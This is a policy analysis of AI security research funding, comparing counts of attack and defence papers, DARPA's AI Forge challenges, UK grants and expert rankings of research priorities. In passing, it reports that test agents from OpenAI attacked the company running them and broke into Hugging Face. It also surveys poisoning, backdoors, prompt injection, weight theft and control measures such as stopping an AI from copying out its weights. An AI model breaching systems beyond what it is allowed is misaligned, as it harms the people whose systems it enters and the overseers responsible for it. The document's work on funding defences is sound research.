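The four main security conferences all publish more attack papers than defence papers, from about 2 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security. The big machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, publish slightly more defence papers. CVPR, a computer vision conference, is an exception within AI, with 4.6 attack papers for each defence paper. The gap between attack and defence papers opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang thinks this is mostly because reviews take years to catch up with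 recent papers.

Zhang also reports an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper across 15 of the further surveys, which makes the imbalance look much worse than 1.24. Much of the difference comes from the averaging method. One of the 15, on jailbreaks, cites 41 attack papers and 8 defence papers, a ratio of 5.13. Another, on defences against attempts to find out whose records were in the training data, cites 17 and 54, a ratio of 0.31. The average of the two ratios is 2.72, yet together the surveys cite 58 attack papers and 62 defence papers. A survey that cites mostly attack papers can raise the average without limit, but one that cites mostly defence papers can't have a ratio below zero. Averaging defence papers per attack paper across the same 15 surveys gives 0.76, or about 1.3 attack papers per defence paper.

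Adding up the papers avoids this problem. The 15 surveys cite 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, and all the further surveys together give about 1.6 to 1. Zhang gives no ratio for a survey of machine unlearning, which aims to remove the effects of chosen data from a trained model. That survey cites 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers, and adding it to the 15 lowers their combined ratio to 1.45 to 1. Some papers probably appear in several of these surveys, so even the pooled figures are rough.

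### Why attacks might be easier to publish

Each new model or feature gives researchers something new to attack, and one new failure can be enough for a paper. A defence has to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much slower or less useful. Zhang gives an example from federated learning, in which several organisations train one model by exchanging updates instead of data. Some attacks reconstruct private data from these updates, but they often work best when an update comes from a single training example. Researchers would not be impressed by a defence that worked only in that case.

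A surprising attack also gives a paper a clear story, whereas a published defence may soon fail. Defences can interfere with one another too. For instance, a change that makes a model harder to fool can make its training data easier to extract.

Research on attacks can also cost less than research on defences. A university laboratory can copy a neural network by measuring a chip's physical emissions with equipment anyone can buy, but preventing this may require a new chip. Companies that build defences often keep them private. Zhang cites a review of model extraction whose writers were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several threats, though some may have existed.

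These explanations are plausible, but Zhang draws them mainly from remarks in the reviews and doesn't test them. Conferences could test the claim about publication by comparing their acceptance rates for attack and defence papers. The near balance among preprints and other venues could arise because security conferences reject more defence papers, or because defence researchers prefer to publish elsewhere.

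One reply Zhang considers is that researchers need to understand how systems fail before they can defend them, so a young field should produce more attacks. Zhang accepts this for new topics but points out that adversarial examples and model extraction are no longer new, and that the gap widened as the field grew. Zhang's answer isn't conclusive, because the systems kept changing, from image classifiers to chatbots to agents.

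The other reply is that useful defences exist but companies have trouble adopting them. CaMeL, which separates an agent's planning from untrusted text, is an example, since developers have to rebuild an agent to use it. Zhang largely agrees and wants support for engineering and maintenance as well as for papers. But defences that stay inside companies don't help other researchers learn what works, so Zhang still wants more public research on defences.

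### Can counts of papers show underinvestment?

Paper counts can't show by themselves how research effort is split between attack and defence, because the ratio depends heavily on which reviews a researcher picks. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews listed 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. The ratio would fall to 1.10 without the review of attacks that need no inside knowledge of a model, or rise to 1.92 if the review of certified defences were left out instead.

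Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. If the average defence paper took 25 per cent more work than the average attack paper, the 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers would represent about equal work. Some attack papers also help defenders at least as much as attackers. Nasr and colleagues' study of 12 broken defences would probably count as attack research under Zhang's rules, but its main use is to help developers see which protections not to trust.

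Zhang's figures support the conclusion that security conferences have published far more attacks than defences, but even a perfect count of both wouldn't show what another million dollars would achieve. Twelve more defences that fail against adaptive attackers, for example, would improve the ratio of defences to attacks without protecting anyone. Funders would learn more from records of spending and staff time, and from checking which of the defences they funded still worked two years later.

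### AI Forge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) are running the AI Forge programme with CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. In January 2026, they met eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA's resulting report, *AI Forge* (June 2026), describes 15 challenges, five each on interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control and adversarial robustness. The five on adversarial robustness are closest to the threats described so far.

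| Robustness challenge | What DARPA wants | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised training data | Limits on how much suspect data can change a model, and tests that reveal a backdoor even if nobody finds the poison | Proven limits cover very few documents when the model is large |
| Adaptive attackers | Defences that notice repeated probing and make attacks more expensive | Attackers can open new accounts or practise on open-weight models |
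| Groups of agents | Ways for agents to cooperate safely when an attacker controls some of them | Agents can copy bad behaviour from one another without any attacker |
| Systems that keep learning | Ways to tell hostile data from ordinary change, and to remove its effects without full retraining | Slow poisoning may look like ordinary change |
| Benchmarks | Tests reliable enough for officials to use when approving a system | Results depend on the attacker's skill and budget |

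Two of the control challenges also concern security. One is to trace where every part of an AI system came from, and the other is to build secure environments that limit what an agent can do. None of the five robustness challenges covers stolen weights, distillation or the sharing of threat intelligence. DARPA assumes that the benefits of systems that keep learning outweigh the risks. Retraining in carefully checked batches might be safer and fast enough for most uses, so a comparison of the two approaches would also be worth funding.

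NSF justifies the programme by saying that companies neglect many national security problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use. The argument is convincing for research on groups of AI agents used by the military and on official approval of weapons-related systems. It is weaker for research on adaptive attacks, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have commercial reasons to stop people hijacking their agents. Public money could still pay for independent tests of those companies' defences.

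Marge (2026), who manages AI Forge for DARPA, told universities in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* to expect projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a guide from GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. In August 2026, the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. New rounds should open about every six months, and DARPA plans to revise the challenges just as often.

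A year is enough time to build a benchmark or try out a new defence, but not to train a doctoral student or see whether the defence keeps working as models change. A team could apply again only if its work still fitted the revised challenges.

### The UK's grants

Britain's AI Security Institute pays outside researchers through several funds. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, as reported in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Each project can get between £50,000 and £200,000, according to the institute's *Grants*, so the fund would pay for only 25 projects at the highest amount. The fund is small for work that involves training models or designing hardware. It covers attempts to get around a model's safeguards, along with subjects such as the misuse of AI, and researchers at universities and non-profits in any country can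 apply.

The Alignment Project is much larger. Its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with individual grants of up to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. It funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. That research could help prevent an agent from attacking the company that runs it, as happened during OpenAI's tests, but it isn't mainly about outsiders who poison data or steal weights. In one project that does bear on poisoning, the non-profit LawZero is building a system that tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it.

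More than 800 teams applied for funding, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, so fewer than one in 13 succeeded. The institute planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but a similar programme that year is now unlikely, according to the project's website. Researchers can't easily hire people when the funding may not be repeated.

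In October 2026, the UK government announced £120 million for the institute to spend on testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). It is unclear how much will reach researchers outside the institute or fund work on attacks on AI systems. The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats.

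### Schmidt Sciences and the AI developers

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, worked with RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks on the 2025 plan for securing agents by Nichols, Nevo and Greaves. The plan sorts its proposals into open problems, research, engineering and communication. Nichols and colleagues treat new ways to red-team agents as partly an open problem, but a standard list of an agent's components as engineering. This supports the second reply to Zhang, because an engineer could do very useful work on such a list that no conference would publish. The experts they consulted complained repeatedly that they couldn't compare defences without a standard testing environment.

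The plan covers only agents, and the work still needs funding. The Alignment Project's funders include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI is also contributing £5.6 million, the only individual contribution for which the AI Security Institute gives a figure. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the applications, which should make it easier for researchers to publish results that embarrass a sponsor than if the company funded them directly.

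Developers also pay outsiders through bug bounties and competitions, such as Gray Swan's agent-hijacking contest. These programmes usually reward people for breaking a system and leave the company to fix it. They are a cost-effective way to find weaknesses but do little to increase public research on defences. A developer could offer a second prize, perhaps a larger one, for a defence that withstands the attacks in the next round.

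### What outside researchers can't reach

Someone with an ordinary account can send attacks to a leading model and read its replies, but usually can't see the weights, switch off the filters or keep using one fixed version. When an attack fails, the researcher may not know whether the model resisted it or a filter blocked it. Kurakin and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and could switch off its filters, so they avoided this problem. Open-weight models give outsiders much more freedom, but the ones in Kurakin's study were far easier to attack, and a defence that greatly improves one of them might add nothing to a stronger model.

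The cost of computing limits research on training data even more. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens needs about 2 × 10²² calculations. If a processor performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, one training run takes about 14,000 processor-hours and costs $28,000. A model ten times as large also needs ten times as much text, so one run costs 100 times as much, or about $2.8 million. An experiment on poisoning needs several runs with different amounts of poison, including none. Partly for this reason, nobody outside the largest companies is likely to find out whether 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a leading model.

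Some funders therefore offer computing as well as money. The Alignment Project advertised up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT. Shared equally among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, enough for about four runs of the smaller model. In AI Forge's first round, researchers use models and computing power through the cloud and state in their proposals how much they need. GovSignals lists no fixed limit per project, and these costs don't count towards the $1.5 million. This arrangement is generous if the programme grants what researchers ask for, but cloud access to a company's model doesn't necessarily include its weights. The Foresight Institute's smaller scheme, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, offers grants, computing and office space in San Francisco and Berlin.

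AI Forge also restricts who can take part. Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, and each can submit only one proposal per round. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and national laboratories can't participate. These rules may make sense for defence work, but they exclude many people who find weaknesses in AI systems, including independent researchers and those at most of the world's universities.

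The UK's new biosecurity laboratory shows that developers can offer far more. OpenAI has promised it £100 million in computing, model credits and trusted access to relevant models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help, according to EconoTimes. A similar agreement for AI security research could give approved researchers versions of leading models that stay unchanged, with and without filters. Developers might reasonably refuse to hand over weights, but researchers could run many experiments on the companies' computers.

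Incident data is harder to obtain than models or computing power. Neither AI Forge nor the Alignment Project lists it among its offerings. Joining MITRE's trusted group requires submitting an incident, which is awkward for a university that runs no large AI product and so has few incidents to report.

Companies could let researchers study private logs without handing them over. A researcher would write a program that counts, for example, how many documents contained hidden instructions and how many times an agent followed them. The company would check the program, run it on its own computers and release only the totals. Staff could plant fake attacks in the logs beforehand to estimate how many real ones the program missed.

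## How do experts rank the research needs, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

A funder choosing the next project needs to know which research would help most, and counts of current papers and grants don't show that. Several groups have therefore asked experts. The ranking by Gekker and colleagues is the most relevant to AI security because it covers theft, sabotage, agents and the sharing of threat intelligence. It is also unusually easy to check, since they published enough figures for readers to work out how some of the experts voted.

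### How Gekker and colleagues scored 68 projects

The ranking took four steps.

1. Researchers invited 30 senior people to an interview, and five accepted. Their ideas informed a first list of 60 projects.
2. Fourteen experts attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects, and the researchers removed duplicates. Each expert then rated the importance of the projects from 1 to 5, and could skip any of them.
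3. Seven other experts, of about 20 invited, estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. Two researchers searched public sources from roughly the past five years and counted the serious efforts already under way on each project.

This produced scores for 68 projects. Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted them to a new scale.

| Expert's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
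|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value used in the average | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

They based these values on the wording of the guide that the experts used. They then calculated a second score:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Cost" here means more than money. It includes technical difficulty and the work of getting organisations to cooperate.

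The conversion turns a rating of 4 into 10 and a rating of 5 into 100, so a few 5s can greatly raise a project's average. If ten experts all give a project a 4, its average importance is 10. If three of them switch to 5, the average rises to 37. On the original scale, it would rise only from 4.0 to 4.3.

A reasonable argument for stretching the scale is that some security projects may be worth ten times as much as others, which an ordinary average would hide. But people use rating scales differently. One expert may give every good idea a 5 while another reserves 5s for one or two, and this conversion gives the first expert far more influence.

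### How much depends on one vote?

For each leading project, Gekker and colleagues published the average importance and a measure of how widely the ratings varied. Readers can work out the individual votes from these two figures. For example, a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI has an average of 46.89, which is 422 divided by nine. The only nine values that add up to 422 are four 100s, two 10s, two 1s and a 0. So nine people rated this project, and four of them gave it a 5, which counts as 100.

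The same method gives the votes for the other projects in this table.

| Project | Votes for 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Published importance | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 4, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 46.89 | 4.00 |
| Government intelligence for AI laboratories | 5, 6, 1, 0, 0 | 46.75 | 4.33 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 5, 5, 2, 0, 0 | 46.00 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing | 4, 7, 0, 0, 0 | 42.73 | 4.36 |
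| AI security resource hub | 1, 1, 5, 4, 1 | 8.75 | 2.75 |

The first four projects rank highest of the 68 by published importance. Ranked by an ordinary average of their ratings, confidential computing would come first among the four and the deterrence strategy last. Everyone who rated confidential computing gave it a 4 or a 5, but a third of those who rated the deterrence strategy gave it a 3 or lower.

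A single vote could also have changed the ranking. If one of the four people who gave the deterrence strategy a 5 had given it a 4, its score would have dropped to 36.89 and it would have fallen from first to seventh. If one of the seven people who gave confidential computing a 4 had given it a 5, it would have scored 50.91 and come first.

A funder should therefore treat the top ten as a group and ignore the order within it. The large gaps are more believable. Ten of the 12 people who rated the resource hub gave it a 3 or lower, so the panel clearly considered it less important than confidential computing.

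The ranks in the paper's summary tables differ slightly from the ranks by score, because Gekker and colleagues merged similar projects and left one out of the cost-effectiveness list. A tamper-resistant module for weights, for instance, is eighth in the summary but ninth by score. According to the appendix, two projects made both top tens, but by score only security auditing did, because risk management for agents ranked eleventh in importance.

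### What makes a project look cost-effective?

The resource hub, an open collection of tools, guidance and training materials, has the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29. Confidential computing has the lowest, 0.02, among the 20 projects with published scores.

Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator. For the hub, 8.75 / 2.29 is about 3.8. For confidential computing, 42.73 / 0.02 is about 2,100, but the published 0.02 could be rounded from anything between 0.015 and 0.025, so the true figure is between 1,700 and 2,850, or roughly 450 to 750 times the hub's. Confidential computing has only about five times the hub's importance, which is far too little to offset that difference.

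The published scores combine effort with the number of existing efforts, so a reader can't tell whether confidential computing scored badly because it is hard or because many companies already work on it. The effort scale probably goes much higher than 5, because on a scale of 1 to 5 the researchers would have had to count at least 340 existing efforts.

The hub's first place also depends on one person, whose rating of 5 contributed 100 of its 105 points. If that person had chosen 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, too low for the top ten. Three other projects in that top ten also received only one 5: guidance on incident response, a study of how AI's abilities could affect society, and a standard taxonomy. Each would have dropped out if its 5 had been a 4.

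They may still be good projects. A response playbook, for example, takes little effort to write, and the Hugging Face break-in is a much better reason to write one than the ranking is.

**The equal-share assumption.** The "+ 1" in the formula stands for the new effort a funder might pay for. Gekker and colleagues assume that every effort contributes equally, so a new one gets full credit if nobody else is working on the problem, half if one other group is, and a tenth if nine are. They chose this rule because they had no information about the size or quality of the existing work.

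The assumption can be wrong in either direction. A tenth team may add almost nothing if the other nine are building the same thing, but if each has built one part of a system, the tenth may supply the missing part that makes the others useful. In confidential computing, that part might be secure links between accelerators. The rule also counts a chip manufacturer's entire programme and a small university project as one effort each.

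Miscounting existing efforts affects the scores of neglected projects most. If Gekker and colleagues found no existing effort but a company had one in secret, the project's score should be half as high. They acknowledge that they probably missed private work, and say that existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors. They asked informally about such work, but a company protecting model weights has good reasons not to answer.

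### Did commercial interests shape the list?

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, an AI security company that two of them co-founded and own shares in. Security auditing and specifications for red-teaming scored second and third for cost-effectiveness, and Irregular sells both kinds of service. Its researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, whose products are closely related to the proposals on agents.

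RAND, which co-wrote the paper, had it reviewed by people with no financial interest in the recommendations. The reviewers received the full disclosure and had to consider whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the companies involved. This protects against bias better than a disclosure alone, because the reviewers knew where to look. But they couldn't repeat the workshop with a different list of projects or a differently worded guide.

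The votes for security auditing and red-teaming specifications are somewhat reassuring. Four of 12 raters gave the first a 5, and two of 13 gave the second a 5. Each project would have stayed in the cost-effectiveness top ten if one of its 5s had been a 4, so unlike the resource hub, neither owed its place to one enthusiastic participant.

Bias in the effort estimates and the counts of existing work is harder to rule out. Publishing the anonymous votes, the effort scores and the counts for all 68 projects would let outsiders recalculate the ranking with different assumptions. It would also show which projects the panel rejected, and funders may find that as useful as knowing which ones it liked.

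The panel was small and came largely from the organisers' professional networks. Gekker and colleagues say it may not represent the whole field. A panel with more hospital security staff or academic researchers, for example, might have cared less about foreign states and more about everyday attacks.

### A larger survey with a different question

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked a wider group about 105 areas of technical research. Three of the eight authors, including O'Brien, work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The team invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

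Respondents said how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first measured importance. It said that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of economic damage. The second measured tractability, and said that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

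promise = average importance × average tractability

The ranking covers 76 areas and leaves out 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either question. The top area was forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, which scored 21.25 out of a possible 25. The table shows the areas most closely related to attacks on AI systems.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
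|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Security of groups of agents | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6 or 7 |
| Confidential computing | 23 | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 7 |
| Security of weights and keys | 31 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 4 |
| Defences against poisoning and backdoors | 36 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 4 |
| Supply-chain security | 41 | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 6 or 7 |
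| Access control | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 52 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 4 |

Access control ranks first for importance in this table but only seventh for promise, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. The ranking is therefore more useful to a foundation with a few million dollars to spend than to a government that can afford a ten-year programme. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this and list the important but difficult areas separately. They recommend larger, coordinated programmes of two to five years for supply-chain security and confidential computing.

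The survey had more respondents than the workshop, but fewer people rated each area: the 546 assessments average about five per area. If one of the four people who rated defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection had given one more point on both questions, the area would have scored 14.0 and risen from 51st to about 38th.

Respondents also chose which fields to rate, so the nine people who judged the monitoring of agents were mostly different people from the four who judged prompt injection. Specialists know their own subject best, but they may also overrate it, and the survey was anonymous, so nobody can check. At the workshop, by contrast, mostly the same people rated every project, which makes the scores easier to compare, but few of them could have been experts on everything from chip design to deterrence.

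The two questions also favour threats that could cause very large harm. An attack that steals small amounts from thousands of email users may never cause $10 billion of damage, so defences against it get a low score even if they would help many people. The survey closed in March 2025, so respondents rated prompt injection before the attacks on coding agents and assistants that researchers documented in 2026.

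The rankings omit 29 areas, including everything on privacy and all the work on fooling vision systems, because too few people rated them. Their omission doesn't mean that experts considered them unimportant.

### Consensus without scores

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had more contributors than either scored study, but it doesn't rank anything. The writers started from the 2025 edition, the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent lists of priorities. They sent a draft to a steering committee and the participants in a conference in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments.

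The result has four parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them in use, and making society more resilient. The last became a separate part in 2026 because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough. For AI agents, the priorities include defences against prompt injection, isolated environments, live monitoring, and ways to identify an agent and trace its actions. For open-weight models, they include testing before release what an attacker could do by retraining the model.

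This process is good at finding proposals that people from rival companies and countries can accept, but much less useful for choosing between them. A contributor who wants to add a topic doesn't have to say which other topic should lose funding, so the list tends to grow. The search for broad agreement may also have kept out ideas that a minority considered vital.

The search for common ground may also explain why the *Singapore Consensus*, which sorts its priorities into seven policy areas, has none devoted to the theft of model weights. Contributors included people from American and Chinese AI companies. They share an interest in preventing accidents, but some of their employers accuse others of copying their models.

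The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, are working on a list that fits attacks on AI systems more closely. The National Science Foundation requested it, and the NSF grant record, *EAGER*, lists $250,000 in funding. The planned issue paper, described in *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, will cover securing AI systems, not using AI for cyberattack or defence. It is meant to explain where ordinary cybersecurity falls short and which research looks promising.

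The National Academies held a meeting on 20 and 21 April 2026 to gather ideas. D'Amico (2026), in *Securing AI Systems*, reports that the speakers came from organisations including Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm. The agenda (National Academies, *Securing AI Systems*, 2026) had sessions on defining AI security, threat models, adapting older security methods, agents, and evaluation. The final session, on research priorities, lasted 50 minutes, which is enough time to collect suggestions but hardly enough to compare them.

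The issue paper was still in progress in August, and *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026), a September overview of the Academies' AI publications, doesn't list it. In June, the Academies published a different paper on how AI changes cybersecurity in general. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises its conclusion that AI will probably favour attackers at first but could later help defenders. The June paper is useful background, but it doesn't rank research on protecting AI systems.

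### Did the four groups ask the same question?

| | Gekker and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | *Singapore Consensus* | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which projects would most advance AI security for the effort? | Which technical research would most reduce severe harm from AI, given $10 million? | Which technical safety research do experts in many countries agree on? | What research would help secure AI systems? |
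| People | 14 rated importance, 7 rated effort | 53 | More than 100 | Panels and an open audience |
| Government policy | Included | Excluded | Excluded | Not the main subject |
| Result | Scores | Scores | Unranked list | Paper in progress |

The questions overlap, but no two are the same. A deterrence strategy could come first in the workshop's ranking but could not appear in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, which covered only technical work. The scores also can't be combined, because their spreads differ widely. In the survey, the most promising area scored less than five times as high as the least promising, while in the workshop's cost-effectiveness ranking, the resource hub scored about 115 times as high as confidential computing.

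The next table compares what each group concluded about the main topics.

| Topic | Gekker and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | *Singapore Consensus* | National Academies meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Permissions 3rd in importance | Monitoring 4th, security of groups 8th | Priority, with a companion report | Full session |
| Testing and auditing | Security audits 8th in importance, 2nd in cost-effectiveness | Tests of dangerous abilities near the top | Priority | Full session |
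| Sharing incidents and intelligence | From government 2nd, between organisations 7th | Outside the survey's scope | Priority | No separate session |
| Confidential computing | 4th in importance, last of 20 in cost-effectiveness | 23rd; important but difficult | Not a main priority | No separate session |
| Stolen weights | Tamper-resistant module 9th in importance | 31st | Not one of the seven policy areas | No separate session |
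| Prompt injection | No published score | 51st | Priority for agents | No separate session |
| Data poisoning | No published score | Defence 36th, detection 52nd | Not a main priority | No separate session |

All four groups gave agents a prominent place. Monitoring agents and securing groups of agents were also among the five areas on which survey respondents disagreed least. The respondents gave their ratings more than a year before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, so they weren't reacting to that incident.

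However, the four groups are not fully independent. The Singapore writers drew on earlier lists, and Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote Gekker and colleagues' paper, had also commented on O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Experts who read the same papers and meet at the same conferences can overlook the same problems.

Both scored studies rate **confidential computing** as important but hard. The agreement on importance is convincing because the two groups put it near the top on different scales. The agreement on difficulty is weaker. On average, survey respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that $10 million would bring real progress (3.43 for tractability, between "neutral" and "agree"). Its low score in the workshop's ranking partly reflects how many others are working on it. A small grant might therefore pay for a useful piece of the work, such as a common format for attestation reports,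 even though a complete system needs far more money.

Gekker and colleagues' panel ranked formal verification tenth in importance, while O'Brien and colleagues' respondents ranked it 54th, but the two groups were ranking different work. The workshop panel ranked a project to prove that an AI system can't take certain actions, such as copying its own weights out. The survey respondents ranked research on proving that models themselves behave safely. Proving that a barrier against such actions holds may be much easier than proving how a huge model will behave, so both groups could be right.

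Prompt injection and poisoning are among the most studied attacks on AI, but neither ranks near the top in either of the scored studies. Gekker and colleagues published scores for only 20 of their 68 projects, so we can't tell whether the panel rated such projects poorly or never considered them. The survey's result for each attack comes from four people. This is too little evidence for a funder to conclude that either problem matters less than the others, and the later attacks on real agents are a strong reason to rate prompt injection higher now.

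The *Singapore Consensus* also points out that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so the best next investment may be in getting companies to use those methods. A ranking of research can't settle whether it is.

### Testing the experts

Organisers could find out how much of a ranking is chance by asking two separate panels to rank the same list of projects. If the two top tens had only three projects in common, a funder would know not to rely on either ranking. Organisers could also ask each panel to divide an imaginary $100 million between the projects. This would force panellists to choose between projects, which a rating scale doesn't, and would show whether they thought the best project deserved ten times as much as the next or only slightly more.

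Some of the ratings are also predictions that researchers can check. For example, respondents told O'Brien and colleagues that $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress in monitoring agents. In March 2027, two years after the survey ended, researchers could identify the areas that received about that much new money and ask independent judges, who haven't seen the original scores, how far each one has advanced. If the areas with high tractability scores had not advanced further than the others, funders would have good reason to give such ratings less weight.
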